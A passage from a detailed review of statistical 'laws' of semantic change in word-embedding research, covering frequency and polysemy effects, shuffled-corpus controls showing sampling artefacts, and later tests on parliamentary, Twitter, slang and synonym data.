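In all seven runs, the coefficient for frequency was negative, the coefficient for polysemy was positive, and both were statistically significant. Their sizes vary a good deal between corpora and between the two versions of the paper.

| | Berlin version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors | SVD | SGNS |
| Words | 10,000 most common, without proper names | More than 500 occurrences in both decades |
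| Frequency coefficient | −1.26 to −0.27 | −1.24 to −0.30 |
| Polysemy coefficient | 0.37 to 0.77 | 0.08 to 0.53 |

The range for frequency hardly changed, but the polysemy coefficients fell, and the smallest is now close to zero. The law of innovation therefore depends more on the method than the law of conformity does. In the Berlin version, the line for polysemy also bent at the high end in some corpora, which a true power law would not do, but the bend did not appear with SGNS.

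In Berlin they also claimed that frequency and polysemy together explained between 48% and 88% of the variance in rates of change, and called the two perhaps the most crucial linguistic factors. They dropped the figure from the revised version. It was based on marginal R², which normally counts everything in the formula except the word constants and the error. That would include the decade constants, so some of the explained variance may have come from differences between decades.

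COHA gave the strongest frequency effects in the Berlin version. Without it, the effects ranged only from −0.66 to −0.27. Hamilton and colleagues thought this was probably because COHA is small, and a small sample adds random variation that "may artificially inflate the effect of frequency". If a word occurs 600 times in each of two decades, its neighbours will differ somewhat between the decades by chance, even if its use hasn't changed. For a word that occurs 600,000 times, these chance differences mostly average out. So common words would look more stable than rare ones even if no meanings had changed.

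The researchers say they switched to SGNS vectors because of this problem. They argue that SGNS avoids it because each decade's vectors start from the previous decade's, so a rare word, which the program adjusts only a few times, tends to stay near where it was. They add that the bias might even run the other way, since common words get more adjustments and so can move further. If so, the law of conformity would hold in spite of the method. But in the Berlin version they reported that starting from the previous decade's vectors had a negligible effect on their results, so it is hard to see how doing this could remove a bias.

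### What a coefficient means for two words

Suppose a company is choosing between two words for an instruction to its agents. People use both in equally varied contexts, but one is ten times as common as the other. How much less would we expect the more common word's meaning to change over a decade?

The answer depends on which logarithm the researchers used, and they don't say. They wrote their code in Python, where the standard logarithm is the natural one, so natural logarithms are the best guess. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3. Multiplying by the weakest and strongest coefficients gives

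0.30 × 2.30 ≈ 0.69 and 1.24 × 2.30 ≈ 2.86

The common word should therefore score between 0.69 and 2.86 standard deviations lower than the rarer word. If the scores follow a bell curve and the rarer word is average, a difference of 0.69 would put the common word in the most stable quarter of the vocabulary, and a difference of 2.86 would put it in the most stable 0.2%. With base-10 logarithms, the difference would be between 0.30 and 1.24 standard deviations.

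These are differences in the normalised score, not in distance. To get back to distance, we have to undo the normalisation. If s is the standard deviation of the log distances, the scaling relation becomes

Δ(w) ∝ f(w)^(s × β_f) × d(w)^(s × β_d)

so the exponent is the coefficient multiplied by s. The researchers don't report s. If it were 0.5, the word that is ten times as common would move this far, as a share of the rarer word's distance:

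| Coefficient | If the coefficient were the exponent | If s is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 50% | 71% |
| −1.24 | 6% | 24% |

The scaling relation as printed corresponds to the middle column, which makes the effect look larger than it would be with this value of s. Each corpus also has its own s, so if one language's coefficient is twice another's, its exponent isn't necessarily twice as large.

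The same problem arises with the released data, which contain cosines. Hamilton and colleagues suggest converting these to angles between the vectors. For small changes, halving the angle cuts the cosine distance to about a quarter, so the exponent for cosine distance is about twice the exponent for the angle. Normalisation removes this difference, so the regression would give nearly the same coefficients for both measures.

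The coefficients for meaning, which range from −1.24 to −0.30, can't be compared with the rule for irregular verbs that Lieberman and colleagues found. That rule amounts to an exponent of −0.5, which describes actual rates, while the coefficients for meaning are in standard deviations, so it is not meaningful that −0.5 lies inside their range.

The coefficients for polysemy have the same limitation. If the minus sign does belong outside the logarithm, a word whose neighbours are half as connected to each other should score between 0.06 and 0.37 standard deviations higher. Halving a word's frequency should raise its score by between 0.21 and 0.86. Frequency also varies by a factor of hundreds or more, even among the 10,000 most common words. For a company picking a stable term, frequency is therefore a better guide than polysemy, though only for changes over a decade.

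### Proposed causes

Hamilton and colleagues suggest two explanations for the law of conformity. One is that people make mistakes when they learn rare words. Someone who has seen "nonplussed" only a few times may think it means "unimpressed", when it traditionally means "bewildered", and then use it that way with others who have seen it just as rarely. They compare this to genetic drift, in which a gene spreads through a small population by chance.

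The other explanation is a conformity bias, which gave the law its name. People may be less willing to accept a new use of a common word because everyone knows how it is normally used. A speaker who called a car a "house" would be corrected or ignored. This resembles purifying selection in biology, which removes harmful mutations from a population. Learning errors would make rare words change faster by producing more new uses, while a conformity bias would keep common words stable by stopping new uses from catching on. Word vectors cannot distinguish the two explanations because they reflect only the uses that ended up in books.

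The researchers suggest that the law of innovation may result from the same processes acting on individual senses. A word with many senses usually has some rare ones. If rare senses are unstable in the way that rare words are, such a word has more senses that can change, and its vector will move even if its main sense stays the same.

They also suggest that having many senses may cause a word to change, whereas linguists had mostly argued that change produces new senses. Measuring polysemy before the change helps a little but doesn't settle the direction of causation. In the 1920s "broadcast" occurred in both farming and radio contexts, so its polysemy score was probably high, and by the 1930s it had moved further towards radio. The regression would count this as polysemy followed by change, although the change was already under way and had produced the second sense.

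Hamilton's team wrote that their results "cannot confirm such causal links", but they recommended that other researchers use the law of conformity as a starting assumption. For example, someone who finds that verbs change meaning faster than nouns should first check whether the verbs in the sample are rarer. This advice is sensible even if the method of measurement partly causes the pattern, which is a real possibility because shuffled text, in which no word can have changed its meaning, gives similar results.

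## The control test: how much of the laws is an artefact of measurement

Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017), in *Outta Control*, tested both laws by repeating the analysis on a control condition, text in which no word could have changed its meaning. They argued that a law of semantic change should hold in real historical text and disappear, or at least weaken, in the control. Drug trials include a placebo group for the same reason, because if patients on the placebo recover just as quickly, the drug didn't cause the recovery.

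### Text in which nothing can change

The real text consisted of 5-grams (runs of five consecutive words) from English fiction in Google Books. The team drew 10 million at random for each year from 1900 to 1999, so that years with more books would not dominate, and grouped them by decade.

The shuffled corpus was made by pooling the 5-grams from all ten decades and redistributing them among the decades at random. Suppose "gay" meant cheerful in nine tenths of its uses in the 1900s and in one tenth in the 1990s. After shuffling, each decade has about the same mixture of the two senses. The shuffled corpus matches the real one in size, vocabulary and overall variety of uses, but its decades differ only by chance.

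They also made a control from a single year by drawing 30 random samples of 10 million 5-grams from all 250 million for 1999. For each word, they averaged the distances between its vectors in the 30 samples. A word's meaning doesn't change between random samples of the same year's text, so any distance is noise.

The team first checked that the shuffled corpus behaved as a control should. As expected, words moved less in it than in real text, moved by the same amount in every decade, and differed less from each other in how far they moved. Even so, the average distance words moved was well above zero in every shuffled decade, so a researcher who didn't know about the shuffling would have reported a century of steady semantic change.

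### The two laws in shuffled text

Dubossarsky and his co-authors then repeated Hamilton and colleagues' analysis on the 10,000 most common words. They used SVD vectors, as in the Berlin version, and Hamilton's own code for the polysemy scores. Across all decades, the correlation between a word's frequency and how far it moved was −0.748 in the real text and −0.747 in the shuffled text.

They also fitted the regression without the decade constants, and did the same with plain PPMI vectors. The table shows how much of the variance in change scores each set of predictors explained. The last row concerns a third law, which I discuss after the first two.

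| Predictors | SVD, real text | SVD, shuffled | PPMI, real text | PPMI, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 67% | 56% | 8% | 0% |
| Frequency and polysemy | 68% | 60% | 9% | 4% |
| Frequency and prototypicality | 65% | 60% | 2% | 0% |

With SVD vectors and both of Hamilton's predictors, the real text gave coefficients of −1.22 for frequency and 0.43 for polysemy. Both are within the ranges that Hamilton's team reported, so the replication worked. But the shuffled text gave −1.12 and 0.40, which are also within those ranges. The law of conformity and the law of innovation therefore appear in the shuffled text at nearly full strength.

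Polysemy also added very little to the explained variance in the real text, raising it from 67% to 68%. It added more in the shuffled text, raising it from 56% to 60%, although the change measured there is noise.

### Why common words seem to stand still

Dubossarsky and colleagues prove that, for any kind of vector, the expected distance between two samples of an unchanged word is above 0 unless its vector comes out identical every time. If the vectors are scaled to a length of 1, the expected cosine distance between two independent samples equals the variance of the word's vector, summed over its dimensions. They recommend measuring this variance first and trusting only distances that exceed it.

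For vectors of raw counts, they also prove that the expected distance falls as a word becomes more common. To see by how much, take a word with 100 possible neighbours, each with probability p = 1/100. The sum of the squared probabilities, S, is 100 × (1/100)² = 0.01. Now take two random samples of text, each containing n neighbours of the word. The vector for each sample lists how often each neighbour turned up.

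The numerator of the cosine is the sum of the products of matching counts. We expect each neighbour to appear n × p times in each sample, and the samples are independent, so the expected product is n²p². The sum over all neighbours is n²S.

The lengths of the vectors go on the bottom. To get a squared length, we multiply each count by itself. A count that is high by luck is then multiplied by the same lucky count, so the luck doesn't average out. The expected square is n²p² + np(1 − p), which adds up to n²S + n(1 − S). Chance makes both vectors longer without making them any more alike. Dividing the top by the bottom gives, to a good approximation,

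expected cosine ≈ nS / (nS + 1 − S)

expected distance ≈ (1 − S) / (nS + 1 − S)

With 100 neighbours in each sample, the expected distance is 0.99/1.99, or about 0.50. With 10,000 it is 0.99/100.99, or about 0.01. The word hasn't changed in either case, but it seems to move about 50 times as far when the samples are small. This happens because each small sample misses about 37 of the 100 possible neighbours, and the two samples miss different ones. With Hamilton's window of four words on either side, 100 neighbours come from about 13 occurrences of the word, and 10,000 come from 1,250.

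When n is large, the expected distance is roughly 1/(nS), so a word that is ten times as common seems to move a tenth as far. Sampling alone therefore produces a power law with an exponent of −1, which has the same form as the law of conformity.

The formula also reproduces the law of innovation. Suppose another word has a second sense with 100 neighbours of its own, giving it 200 equally likely neighbours in total and an S of 0.005.

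| Neighbours in each sample | Expected distance, one sense | Expected distance, two senses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.020 |

At the same frequency, a word with two senses seems to move up to twice as far as a word with one, because its occurrences are spread more thinly over its neighbours and each sample includes a different selection of them. Dubossarsky and colleagues also prove a version of this for words whose senses have separate sets of neighbours.

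Their proofs about frequency and polysemy replace the cosine with the first terms of a series, which is accurate only if most of a word's occurrences have the same neighbour. In the example above, two neighbours picked at random are different words about 99% of the time, so the series is a poor approximation. The calculation here uses a different approximation and gives the same direction for both effects, so the conclusions seem safe even if the proofs need repair.

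### Which vectors have the problem

The 30 samples from 1999 show how strongly each kind of vector depends on frequency when nothing has changed.

| Vectors | Correlation between frequency and apparent change |
|---|---|
| Raw counts | −0.915 |
| PPMI | −0.295 |
| SVD | −0.793 |

The raw counts behave as the formula predicts. PPMI removes most of the dependence on frequency, but SVD, which compresses the PPMI table, brings most of it back. To find out why, the team compared each word's PPMI vector with its compressed version and found that SVD had distorted the vectors of rare words more than those of common ones.

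PPMI is the least biased of the three, but it was the worst of Hamilton's methods at finding real shifts.

The same problem appears in comparisons between communities. *Dialectograms* (2023) compares how they use the same words, using vectors from GloVe, another popular program. Common words again had smaller distances. The researchers varied how much weight GloVe gives to frequent pairs of words and concluded that the correlation between frequency and distance was an artefact of the vectors.

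### The defence: starting from the previous decade

Hamilton's team had switched to SGNS vectors, initialising each decade's from the previous decade's, to avoid this sampling problem. If the switch works, the control test refutes the Berlin results but not the revised ones.

The 2017 paper doesn't settle the matter. Its only evidence on SGNS is a footnote that reports "similar results" for the 1999 samples and gives no figures. The researchers don't state how they initialised the vectors. They probably didn't use Hamilton's method, because 30 random samples from one year have no order, so there is no earlier sample to start from. Hamilton's method would have suited the shuffled decades, but the results for those cover only SVD and PPMI.

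Dubossarsky and colleagues do give a theoretical reason to expect the same bias in SGNS. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg had shown that SGNS implicitly compresses much the same table of word associations as SVD does. But that result concerns what SGNS is trained to learn, so it doesn't answer Hamilton's defence, which is about where its training starts. Dubossarsky and colleagues leave the question of whether prediction-based vectors have built-in biases to future research.

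A 2019 follow-up by Dubossarsky, Hengchen and colleagues, *Time-Out*, ran the shuffled control on SGNS properly, though again without Hamilton's starting point. The team used COHA from 1920 to 1970, trained each decade separately and aligned the results with Procrustes. The average word moved only 0.033 further in the real text than in the shuffled text. They then trained all the decades together, after replacing each word under study with a dated version such as "broadcast_1920" and leaving its neighbours undated. These vectors needed no alignment, and the gap between real and shuffled text grew to 0.059. For PPMI, which needs no alignment anyway, the same method raised the gap only from 0.028 to 0.033. The team concluded that alignment adds noise on top of the noise from sampling.

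Kaiser, Schlechtweg and colleagues (2020), in *IMS at SemEval-2020 Task 1*, came closer to testing the defence. They trained SGNS on one SemEval period and used the result as the starting point for the other, with vectors of 5 to 1,000 numbers. The distances showed a clear frequency bias that grew with vector length, and the rankings got worse as the bias grew. When they altered the texts so that every target word occurred exactly 200 times, the bias disappeared. Hamilton's vectors had 300 numbers, well above the length that worked best in three of the four languages. So the claim that SGNS vectors with this starting point "do not suffer from this issue" is too strong, at least for corpora of this size.

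The bias may not favour the law of conformity, though. Kaiser and colleagues suspected that it came from the number of times the program adjusts each word. If so, it is the bias in the opposite direction that Hamilton's team had mentioned, which could hide the law but not produce it. But more rounds of training sometimes made the bias smaller, which doesn't fit this explanation, and Kaiser's team could not work out why.

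The decisive experiment would be to run Hamilton's version of SGNS on shuffled decades and see whether the frequency coefficient is still negative. Neither the 2017 paper nor these two follow-ups report doing this. Until someone does, the defence of the revised law of conformity is plausible but unproven.

### The law of prototypicality

In 2015, Dubossarsky, Tsvetkov and colleagues proposed that words near the centre of their category change meaning more slowly than words at its edge. For example, "robin" is nearer the centre of the bird category than "parrot" because a robin is a more typical bird. The proposal became known as the law of prototypicality, and Dubossarsky (2018) reprinted the study in his doctoral thesis, *Semantic change at large*. The linguist Dirk Geeraerts had earlier argued for the idea from a few case studies.

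The 2015 team trained word2vec on English fiction from 1850 to 2009, starting each year from the previous year's vectors. They then grouped the 7,000 most common words into clusters with similar vectors. One cluster contained "sword", "spear" and "dagger", which were 0.06, 0.07 and 0.09 away from the cluster's centre, the average of its members' vectors. "Sword" was the closest, so it counts as the most typical of the three.

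Words further from the centre of their cluster moved more over the next ten years. In the 1950s the correlation was a little above 0.3, and the general pattern was the same throughout the century. It was much weaker when the researchers measured distances to the centres of randomly chosen clusters, which was their control at the time. The correlation was highest with about 3,500 clusters, an average of two words each, so many of these "categories" must have been single words or pairs of near-synonyms.

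Sampling noise could produce the same pattern. If a rare word's vector is noisy, the noise can put it far from the centre of its cluster in 1950 and, in 1960, far from where it was in 1950. Using random centres doesn't rule this out.

In the 2017 paper, Dubossarsky and his co-authors tested their own law against the shuffled control. They concluded that it still held, but in a much weaker form, with prototypicality adding 5% to the variance explained. According to the thesis, the original study had implied 10%, roughly the square of a correlation of 0.3.

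This reading is generous. With SVD vectors, the coefficient for prototypicality was 0.22 in the real text and 0.21 in the shuffled text, and similar results counted against Hamilton's laws. PPMI vectors give better evidence, with a coefficient of 0.12 in the real text and 0.02 in the shuffled text. That effect looks real but tiny, since frequency and prototypicality together explained 2% of the variance. Like the test of Hamilton's laws, the 2017 test also didn't use the year-by-year word2vec vectors of the original study.

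### What remains

Dubossarsky and colleagues conclude that frequency probably does affect semantic change, but only a little. In his thesis, Dubossarsky estimates that the law of conformity shrank to about 15% of its reported size and the law of innovation vanished. The 15% probably comes from the SVD results, where frequency explained 67% of the variance in real text and 56% in shuffled text. The difference of 11 points is about a sixth of 67.

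That subtraction is rough. The two percentages are shares of different totals, because words vary less in how far they move when the text is shuffled. Shuffling also evens out each word's frequency across decades. "Radio" was rare in the 1900s and common by the 1930s, but it is equally common in every decade of the shuffled corpus. Its real vector for the 1900s would therefore contain noise that the shuffled corpus doesn't reproduce, so some of the 11 points may also be noise.

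The two controls disagree about whether PPMI shows a real effect of frequency. Frequency explains 8% of the variance in real text and 0% in shuffled text, which suggests that the effect is real. But in the 1999 samples, the PPMI correlation with frequency was −0.295, or about 9% of the variance when squared, as much as in the real text. Those samples were noisier, possibly because each was a tenth of the size of a decade.

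The law of innovation may have more support than the thesis suggests. With PPMI vectors, the coefficient for polysemy was 0.49 in the real text and −0.52 in the shuffled text. The effect is hard to dismiss as an artefact because it reverses when the real history is removed. However, the frequency coefficients were −0.69 and 0.53, similar in size to the polysemy coefficients but opposite in sign. This often happens when two predictors are so closely related that a regression can't separate their effects. Polysemy and frequency together explained only 9% of the variance in the real text, so even if the effect exists, it would be of little use for predicting which words will change.

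This removes most of the reason for a company to choose common words for its agents' instructions in the hope that their meanings will last longer. It also affects checks on whether a term has drifted. If "high-risk" appears 50 times in last year's documents and 5,000 times in this year's, the company should first measure the distance between two random samples of those sizes from the same year.

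Some researchers now build this kind of comparison into their measurements. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) follows words on MoltBook, a social network for AI agents, and on PTT, a Taiwanese discussion forum, and divides each word's drift by a baseline for its platform. Words whose frequency held steady drifted on average 1.205 times the baseline on MoltBook and 1.765 times on PTT, though each group had only three to six words. The researchers consider the baseline for another dataset not comparable because that dataset grew from 25 documents in its first week to 644 in its sixth, enough to inflate the distances without any change of meaning.

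## Later tests of the laws, and other proposed regularities

Tests on shuffled text weakened the case for both laws as claims about change over time. In *Words are Malleable*, Azarbonyad, Dehghani and colleagues (2017) examined whether the laws also hold for differences between two groups speaking at the same time. They took 640,184 British parliamentary speeches from the Thatcher years and trained word2vec separately on the Labour and Conservative ones. "Democracy" was near words about freedom and social justice in the Labour vectors, and near words about unity in the Conservative ones.

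They then measured how unstable each word was between the parties and correlated this with the word's frequency, its number of senses in WordNet and a published rating of how concrete it is. They used Pearson correlation, which has the same range as Spearman's but compares the values themselves instead of their order.

| Measure of instability | Frequency | Number of senses | Concreteness |
|---|---|---|---|
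| Linear mapping | −0.63 | 0.11 | −0.31 |
| Neighbours | −0.42 | 0.18 | −0.34 |
| Both combined | −0.51 | 0.22 | −0.39 |

Common words were more stable on every measure, as the law of conformity predicts. The correlations between stability and number of senses were small. In the abstract, the researchers claim that both laws hold, but in the results they write that the law of innovation "does not strongly hold".

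The −0.63 is partly a result of the method. The team fitted a mapping between the two parties' spaces, using 813 very common words whose meaning shouldn't depend on politics. A word's stability is the cosine between its vector and the same vector after it has been mapped into the other party's space and back. The score doesn't use the other party's vector for the word, so it mostly reflects how well the mapping fits the word. The mapping fits common words best because the team fitted it to common words, as they acknowledge. The neighbour measure checks whether a word's nearest neighbours in one party's space are also close to it in the other's, so its −0.42 is better evidence. But rare words also have noisier neighbours, and the team ran no control, such as splitting the speeches at random into two groups and measuring again.

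The low figures for number of senses say little about the law of innovation, because these simple correlations don't hold frequency constant. The standard correction is the partial correlation:

r(change, senses, at equal frequency) = (r_cs − r_cf × r_sf) / √( (1 − r_cf²) × (1 − r_sf²) )

Here r_cs is the correlation between change and senses, r_cf between change and frequency, and r_sf between senses and frequency. Azarbonyad and colleagues don't report r_sf. *Slangvolution* (Keidar, Opedal and colleagues, 2022), a study of slang on Twitter, found a correlation of 0.35 between the logarithms of senses and frequency. With that value, the combined measure's 0.22 becomes about 0.49. So the law of innovation may hold between the parties, or sampling noise may be making words with many senses look less stable, as it did in the shuffled text.

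The team also proposed that abstract words shift in meaning more than concrete ones, as Bréal had thought. Correlations of −0.31 to −0.39 support this law, but they don't control for frequency either.

### Tweets about COVID-19

Guo, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis (2021), in *How COVID-19 Is Changing Our Language*, compared word vectors from about 70 million tweets with coronavirus hashtags, posted between April and June 2020, with vectors from 2 billion tweets posted before 2017. Words common in the older tweets were more stable in meaning, as the law of conformity predicts, but words common in the pandemic tweets were less stable. The researchers call this a new law, which states that the more often a word occurs in texts about an event, the more likely its meaning is to shift.

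The evidence is two scatter plots without coefficients. To align the two sets of vectors, the team assumed that the 1,000 most common words had kept their meanings. They justified this assumption by the law of conformity, so the result partly depends on the law it supports. They reply that the pattern extends far beyond those 1,000 words.

The stability score has a more serious problem. Guo and colleagues copied the round trip from the parliamentary study, but with pure rotations. If the same words are used to fit the rotations in both directions, the second exactly undoes the first, and every word scores 1. The reported scores centre on 0, so the program must have computed something other than the printed formula.

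If the pattern is real, it probably concerns words that had become more common. "Quarantine" must have been far more frequent in tweets with coronavirus hashtags than on Twitter before 2017. Its vector moved away from "swineflu" and "flu" and towards "corona", while the vector for "hero" moved away from "veteran" and "superman" and towards "frontliner". A list of common words in the pandemic tweets contains many like these, whose frequency had jumped because people used them about one subject.

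### Frequency and change in frequency in slang

Keidar and colleagues kept frequency apart from change in frequency. They chose 100 slang words, such as "duckface", and 100 standard words at random, and collected between 200 and 500 tweets containing each word from 2010 and again from 2020. A word's frequency is the number of tweets per day that contain it, averaged over the two years. Its frequency shift is

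log( frequency in 2020 / frequency in 2010 )

after dividing the 2020 counts by 6.4 to allow for the growth of Twitter. A word that falls from 10,000 tweets a day to 5,000 has a shift of −0.69, and so does a word that falls from 10 to 5, although the first is a thousand times as common.

The study measured change in meaning by average pairwise distance, using vectors from RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. It covered 161 words, after dropping those with too few tweets. Standard words changed more than slang words, with average scores of 0.648 and 0.564 on a scale from 0 to 1. Slang words tended to become rarer over the decade and standard words more common.

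To look for causes, the researchers ran an algorithm that starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes each link whose two variables look independent when others are held fixed. Number of senses was associated with change in meaning at first, but this link disappeared once the algorithm accounted for whether a word was slang, because slang words have fewer dictionary senses and also change less. Frequency, frequency shift and part of speech were not linked to change in meaning. The researchers see this as consistent with the control test results.

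The design gives that reading some support. Each word had a similar number of tweets whatever its frequency, so common words didn't have the advantage of larger samples, and the law of conformity did not appear, as expected. But this kind of algorithm treats a weak effect as no effect, and with 161 words it would miss a true correlation of 0.1 about three times in four. The change scores are also hard to trust, since "anticlockwise" had the highest, and random errors in the scores would make real links harder to find.

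### When a word becomes rarer, or the subject changes

A word's vector can move just because the word has become rarer. Andres Karjus, who studies language evolution, simulated this in the slides *Modelling interaction in the lexicon*. In COHA texts from 2000 to 2009, he took 100 nouns and relabelled a random portion of each noun's occurrences as if they were a different word. He then measured the distance between the original noun and this rarer copy. The two have the same meaning, so any distance comes from the difference in frequency.

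All five measures he tried, including raw counts, PPMI and GloVe, showed some bias. Most of the copies that no longer had the original word as their nearest neighbour occurred fewer than 100 times. PPMI showed the least bias, but it was also poor at recognising synonyms.

The calculation for sampling noise in the previous section can be extended to show the size of the effect. If a word with an unchanged meaning has n₁ neighbours in one period's sample and n₂ in the other's, then for raw counts

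expected cosine ≈ √( n₁S / (n₁S + 1 − S) × n₂S / (n₂S + 1 − S) )

For the earlier example of a word with 100 equally likely neighbours (S = 0.01), this gives:

| Neighbours, first period | Neighbours, second period | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.50 |

A common word that becomes rare seems to move almost 30 times as far as one that stays common. Hamilton and colleagues' regression can't account for this because it includes a word's frequency only in the earlier of the two decades. Karjus suggests removing occurrences of real historical words in the same way to find how much apparent change the difference in frequency would produce by itself, and comparing that with the observed change.

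Frequencies often change because people start to write about different things. Karjus, Blythe and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying the dynamics of topical fluctuations in language*, measure this with a quantity they call advection, after the physicists' word for a fluid carrying something along. To find a word's advection, they take the words it typically occurs with and average how much the frequency of each has changed:

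advection = weighted average of log[ (f(t) + 1) / (f(t−1) + 1) ] over the associated words

where f(t) is an associated word's count in period t. The slides give the example of "latte", whose log frequency rose by 1.19 between the 1990s and the 2000s, so it became about 3.3 times as common. Its advection was only 0.07, meaning that words like "cappuccino" rose by about 7% on average. The growth of coffee as a subject therefore explains little of the rise of "latte". Across the nouns in COHA, however, advection and frequency change were positively correlated, and new words tended to appear alongside subjects that were becoming more popular.

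These results concern how often people use a word. Karjus and colleagues argue, without testing it, that an uneven mix of subjects must affect word vectors too. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a bank's reports use "high-risk" nine times near "loan" and once near "fraud", which gives the vector (9, 1). The next year its fraud team writes more reports, and the vector becomes (5, 5). The cosine distance between the two vectors is 0.22, although nobody has changed what they mean by "high-risk". Shuffling the texts doesn't reveal this problem, because it mixes the subjects together as well as the meanings.

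### Do contextual vectors escape the problem?

BERT and similar models compute a vector for each occurrence, so a rare word's vectors needn't be noisier than a common word's. But prototype distance compares averages of these vectors, and an average of ten is less reliable than an average of a thousand. Average pairwise distance doesn't have this bias, but frequency can also affect the vectors themselves, as Keidar and colleagues note, citing a 2021 study by Zhou and others.

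Card (2023), in *Substitution-based Semantic Change Detection using Contextual Embeddings*, found a strong relationship between frequency and apparent change, and built a correction for it. His method hides a word in each sentence where it occurs and has BERT predict the five most likely replacements. For "plane", the commonest replacements in texts from 1810 to 1860 include "line", "point" and "surface". In texts from 1960 to 2010 they include "aircraft" and "jet". Counting them gives the share of each replacement in each period, P and Q, and the raw score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them:

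JSD = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), where M is the average of P and Q

This is 0 if the shares are identical and greatest if the two periods have no replacements in common. Because the raw scores depended on frequency, Card compared each word with others between half and twice as common, drawn from 10,000 random words:

scaled score = share of these words whose raw score is no higher than the word's own

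"Plane" scored 0.97, so it had changed at least as much as 97% of words of similar frequency. Human raters also ranked it as the most changed of the 37 English test words. "Ounce" scored 0.08, though the raters ranked it eleventh. The scaled scores had an average correlation of 0.498 with the human ratings across five sets of words, compared with 0.477 for word2vec-style vectors. The scaled scores did better on English (0.547 against 0.321) but worse on Swedish (0.310 against 0.631) and German (0.563 against 0.712).

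The scaled scores suit a researcher who wants to find words that have changed, but they can't test the law of conformity. The scaling compares each word only with words about as common, so rare and common words get the same spread of scores whether or not common words change more slowly. For the same reason, some words would score 0.97 even if no word had changed meaning. The correction also uses a single frequency for each word, so it groups a word that occurs 1,000 times in each period with one that occurs 1,990 times in one period and 10 times in the other. The second will look more changed for the reason Karjus demonstrated.

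Human ratings can avoid most of these problems. Annotators can read the same number of sentences for every word, so common words don't get larger samples. A search for studies published from 2024 to 2026 found none that compares human-rated change with frequency and number of senses, but suitable data are starting to appear. For *Tracking Semantic Change in Slovene* (2024), three annotators rated pairs of sentences, much as for SemEval, giving 4 to the most closely related uses. "Dokumentarec" (documentary) scored 4, "portal" (doorway or website) 2.1 and "burka" (burqa or farce) 1.2. Many of the recent changes came from new technology or events in the news. To have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, a researcher needs ratings for about 85 words, more than twice as many as the English SemEval list contains.

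### Do synonyms drift apart?

Bréal also proposed the law of differentiation, which holds that over time either synonyms diverge in meaning or one of them disappears. "Spread" and "broadcast" were synonyms in farming until "broadcast" came to refer to radio. The rival law of parallel change, which goes back to the linguist Gustaf Stern in 1921, holds that synonyms tend to change in the same way and so remain synonyms. Stern's example was "swiftly", which changed in meaning from "rapidly" to "immediately" together with its synonyms.

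In 2015, Xu and Kemp tested the laws of differentiation and parallel change on English from the 1890s to the 1990s and found parallel change in about 60% of pairs. According to *A Tale of Two Laws of Semantic Change* (Liétard, Keller and Denis, 2023), they matched each pair of synonyms with a control pair whose words were even closer in the 1890s. If the synonyms were further apart than the control pair by the 1990s, Xu and Kemp counted them as a case of differentiation, and otherwise as parallel change. A 2018 survey by Kutuzov and colleagues credits Xu and Kemp with the law of differentiation, but Xu and Kemp argued against it.

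Liétard and colleagues object that Xu and Kemp used only pairs in which both words had changed. This criterion would exclude "spread" and "broadcast", the textbook case of differentiation, because only "broadcast" changed. Xu and Kemp also had no independent record of which pairs had stayed synonymous, so they couldn't check their method's results.

For their own test, Liétard and colleagues took 5,685 pairs of synonyms from an 1896 book and looked them up in WordNet, which dates from the 1990s. Only 15.1% were still synonyms. Another 22.1% had become a general word and a more specific one, like "seat" and "bench". They estimate that 55% to 80% of synonyms had differentiated, depending on how they count such pairs.

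The researchers may have overestimated how many pairs of synonyms drifted apart. The 1896 book was a guide for writers who wanted to avoid repeating themselves, so it probably listed words that WordNet's editors would not have called synonyms. Some pairs may look as if they drifted apart only because the two sources define "synonym" differently. The researchers could also include only words still in use in the 1990s, so they missed every pair in which one word had died out, which would lower their estimate.

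They also tried to predict from word vectors which pairs would last, and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on pairs that lasted and on pairs that didn't. Their version of Xu and Kemp's control-pair rule scored 0.50, the same as guessing. Word frequencies alone scored 0.55, and frequencies combined with vector distances scored 0.62. The control-pair rule classed 65% of the pairs as no longer synonymous, although this version used different vectors and didn't leave out pairs in which only one word had changed. The evidence now favours differentiation, but by an uncertain margin, and nobody has separated pairs that changed in parallel from pairs that simply stayed the same.

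### A steady loss of similarity

Eger and Mehler (2017), in *On the Linearity of Semantic Change*, studied how a word's similarity to its own earlier use falls as the gap in time grows. They trained word2vec separately for each period. To avoid aligning the resulting vectors, they described each word by a list of its similarities to every other word in the vocabulary, which can be compared directly between periods. For each time gap, they averaged the similarity between a word's lists over all pairs of periods that far apart, then fitted a straight line to the averages.

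| Text | Length of one step | Fall in similarity per step | Variance explained by the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| American English, 1900–2000 | decade | 0.00425 | 98.6% |
| American English, 1810–2000 | decade | 0.00405 | 96.0% |
| German newspaper, 1994–2003 | year | 0.00678 | 98.6% |
| Latin, 400–1300 | century | 0.00228 | 92.3% |

The line also fitted most English words individually, explaining around 85% of the variance for a typical word. The researchers included only nouns, verbs and adjectives that occurred at least 100 times in every period. Some words changed abruptly. The five English words with the largest differences between periods were "web", "implement", "bush", "alan" and "jeff", and the last three are also names.

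Sampling noise can't easily explain the falling line, although the researchers ran no control. If the texts had been shuffled across decades, the 1900s would differ from the 1990s no more than from the 1910s, and the line would be flat. The result for the longer English series is less certain, because its widest gaps all involve the 1810s and 1820s, for which COHA has very little text.

The data don't show whether similarity falls in a straight line or along a curve. At the English rate, a fall by the same proportion each decade instead of the same amount would change the predicted similarity after a century by only about 0.001. A word's vector can also be predicted from its neighbours' vectors in the previous decade. These forecasts were up to 18% more accurate than assuming that no word would change.

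Similarity fell about 16 times as fast in the German newspaper as in COHA, the corpus of American English. German itself is unlikely to have changed that much faster than English. Much of what Eger and Mehler measured in the German text is probably change in the topics covered, because a newspaper follows the news, whereas COHA balances several genres.

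## How language models degrade on text written after their training data

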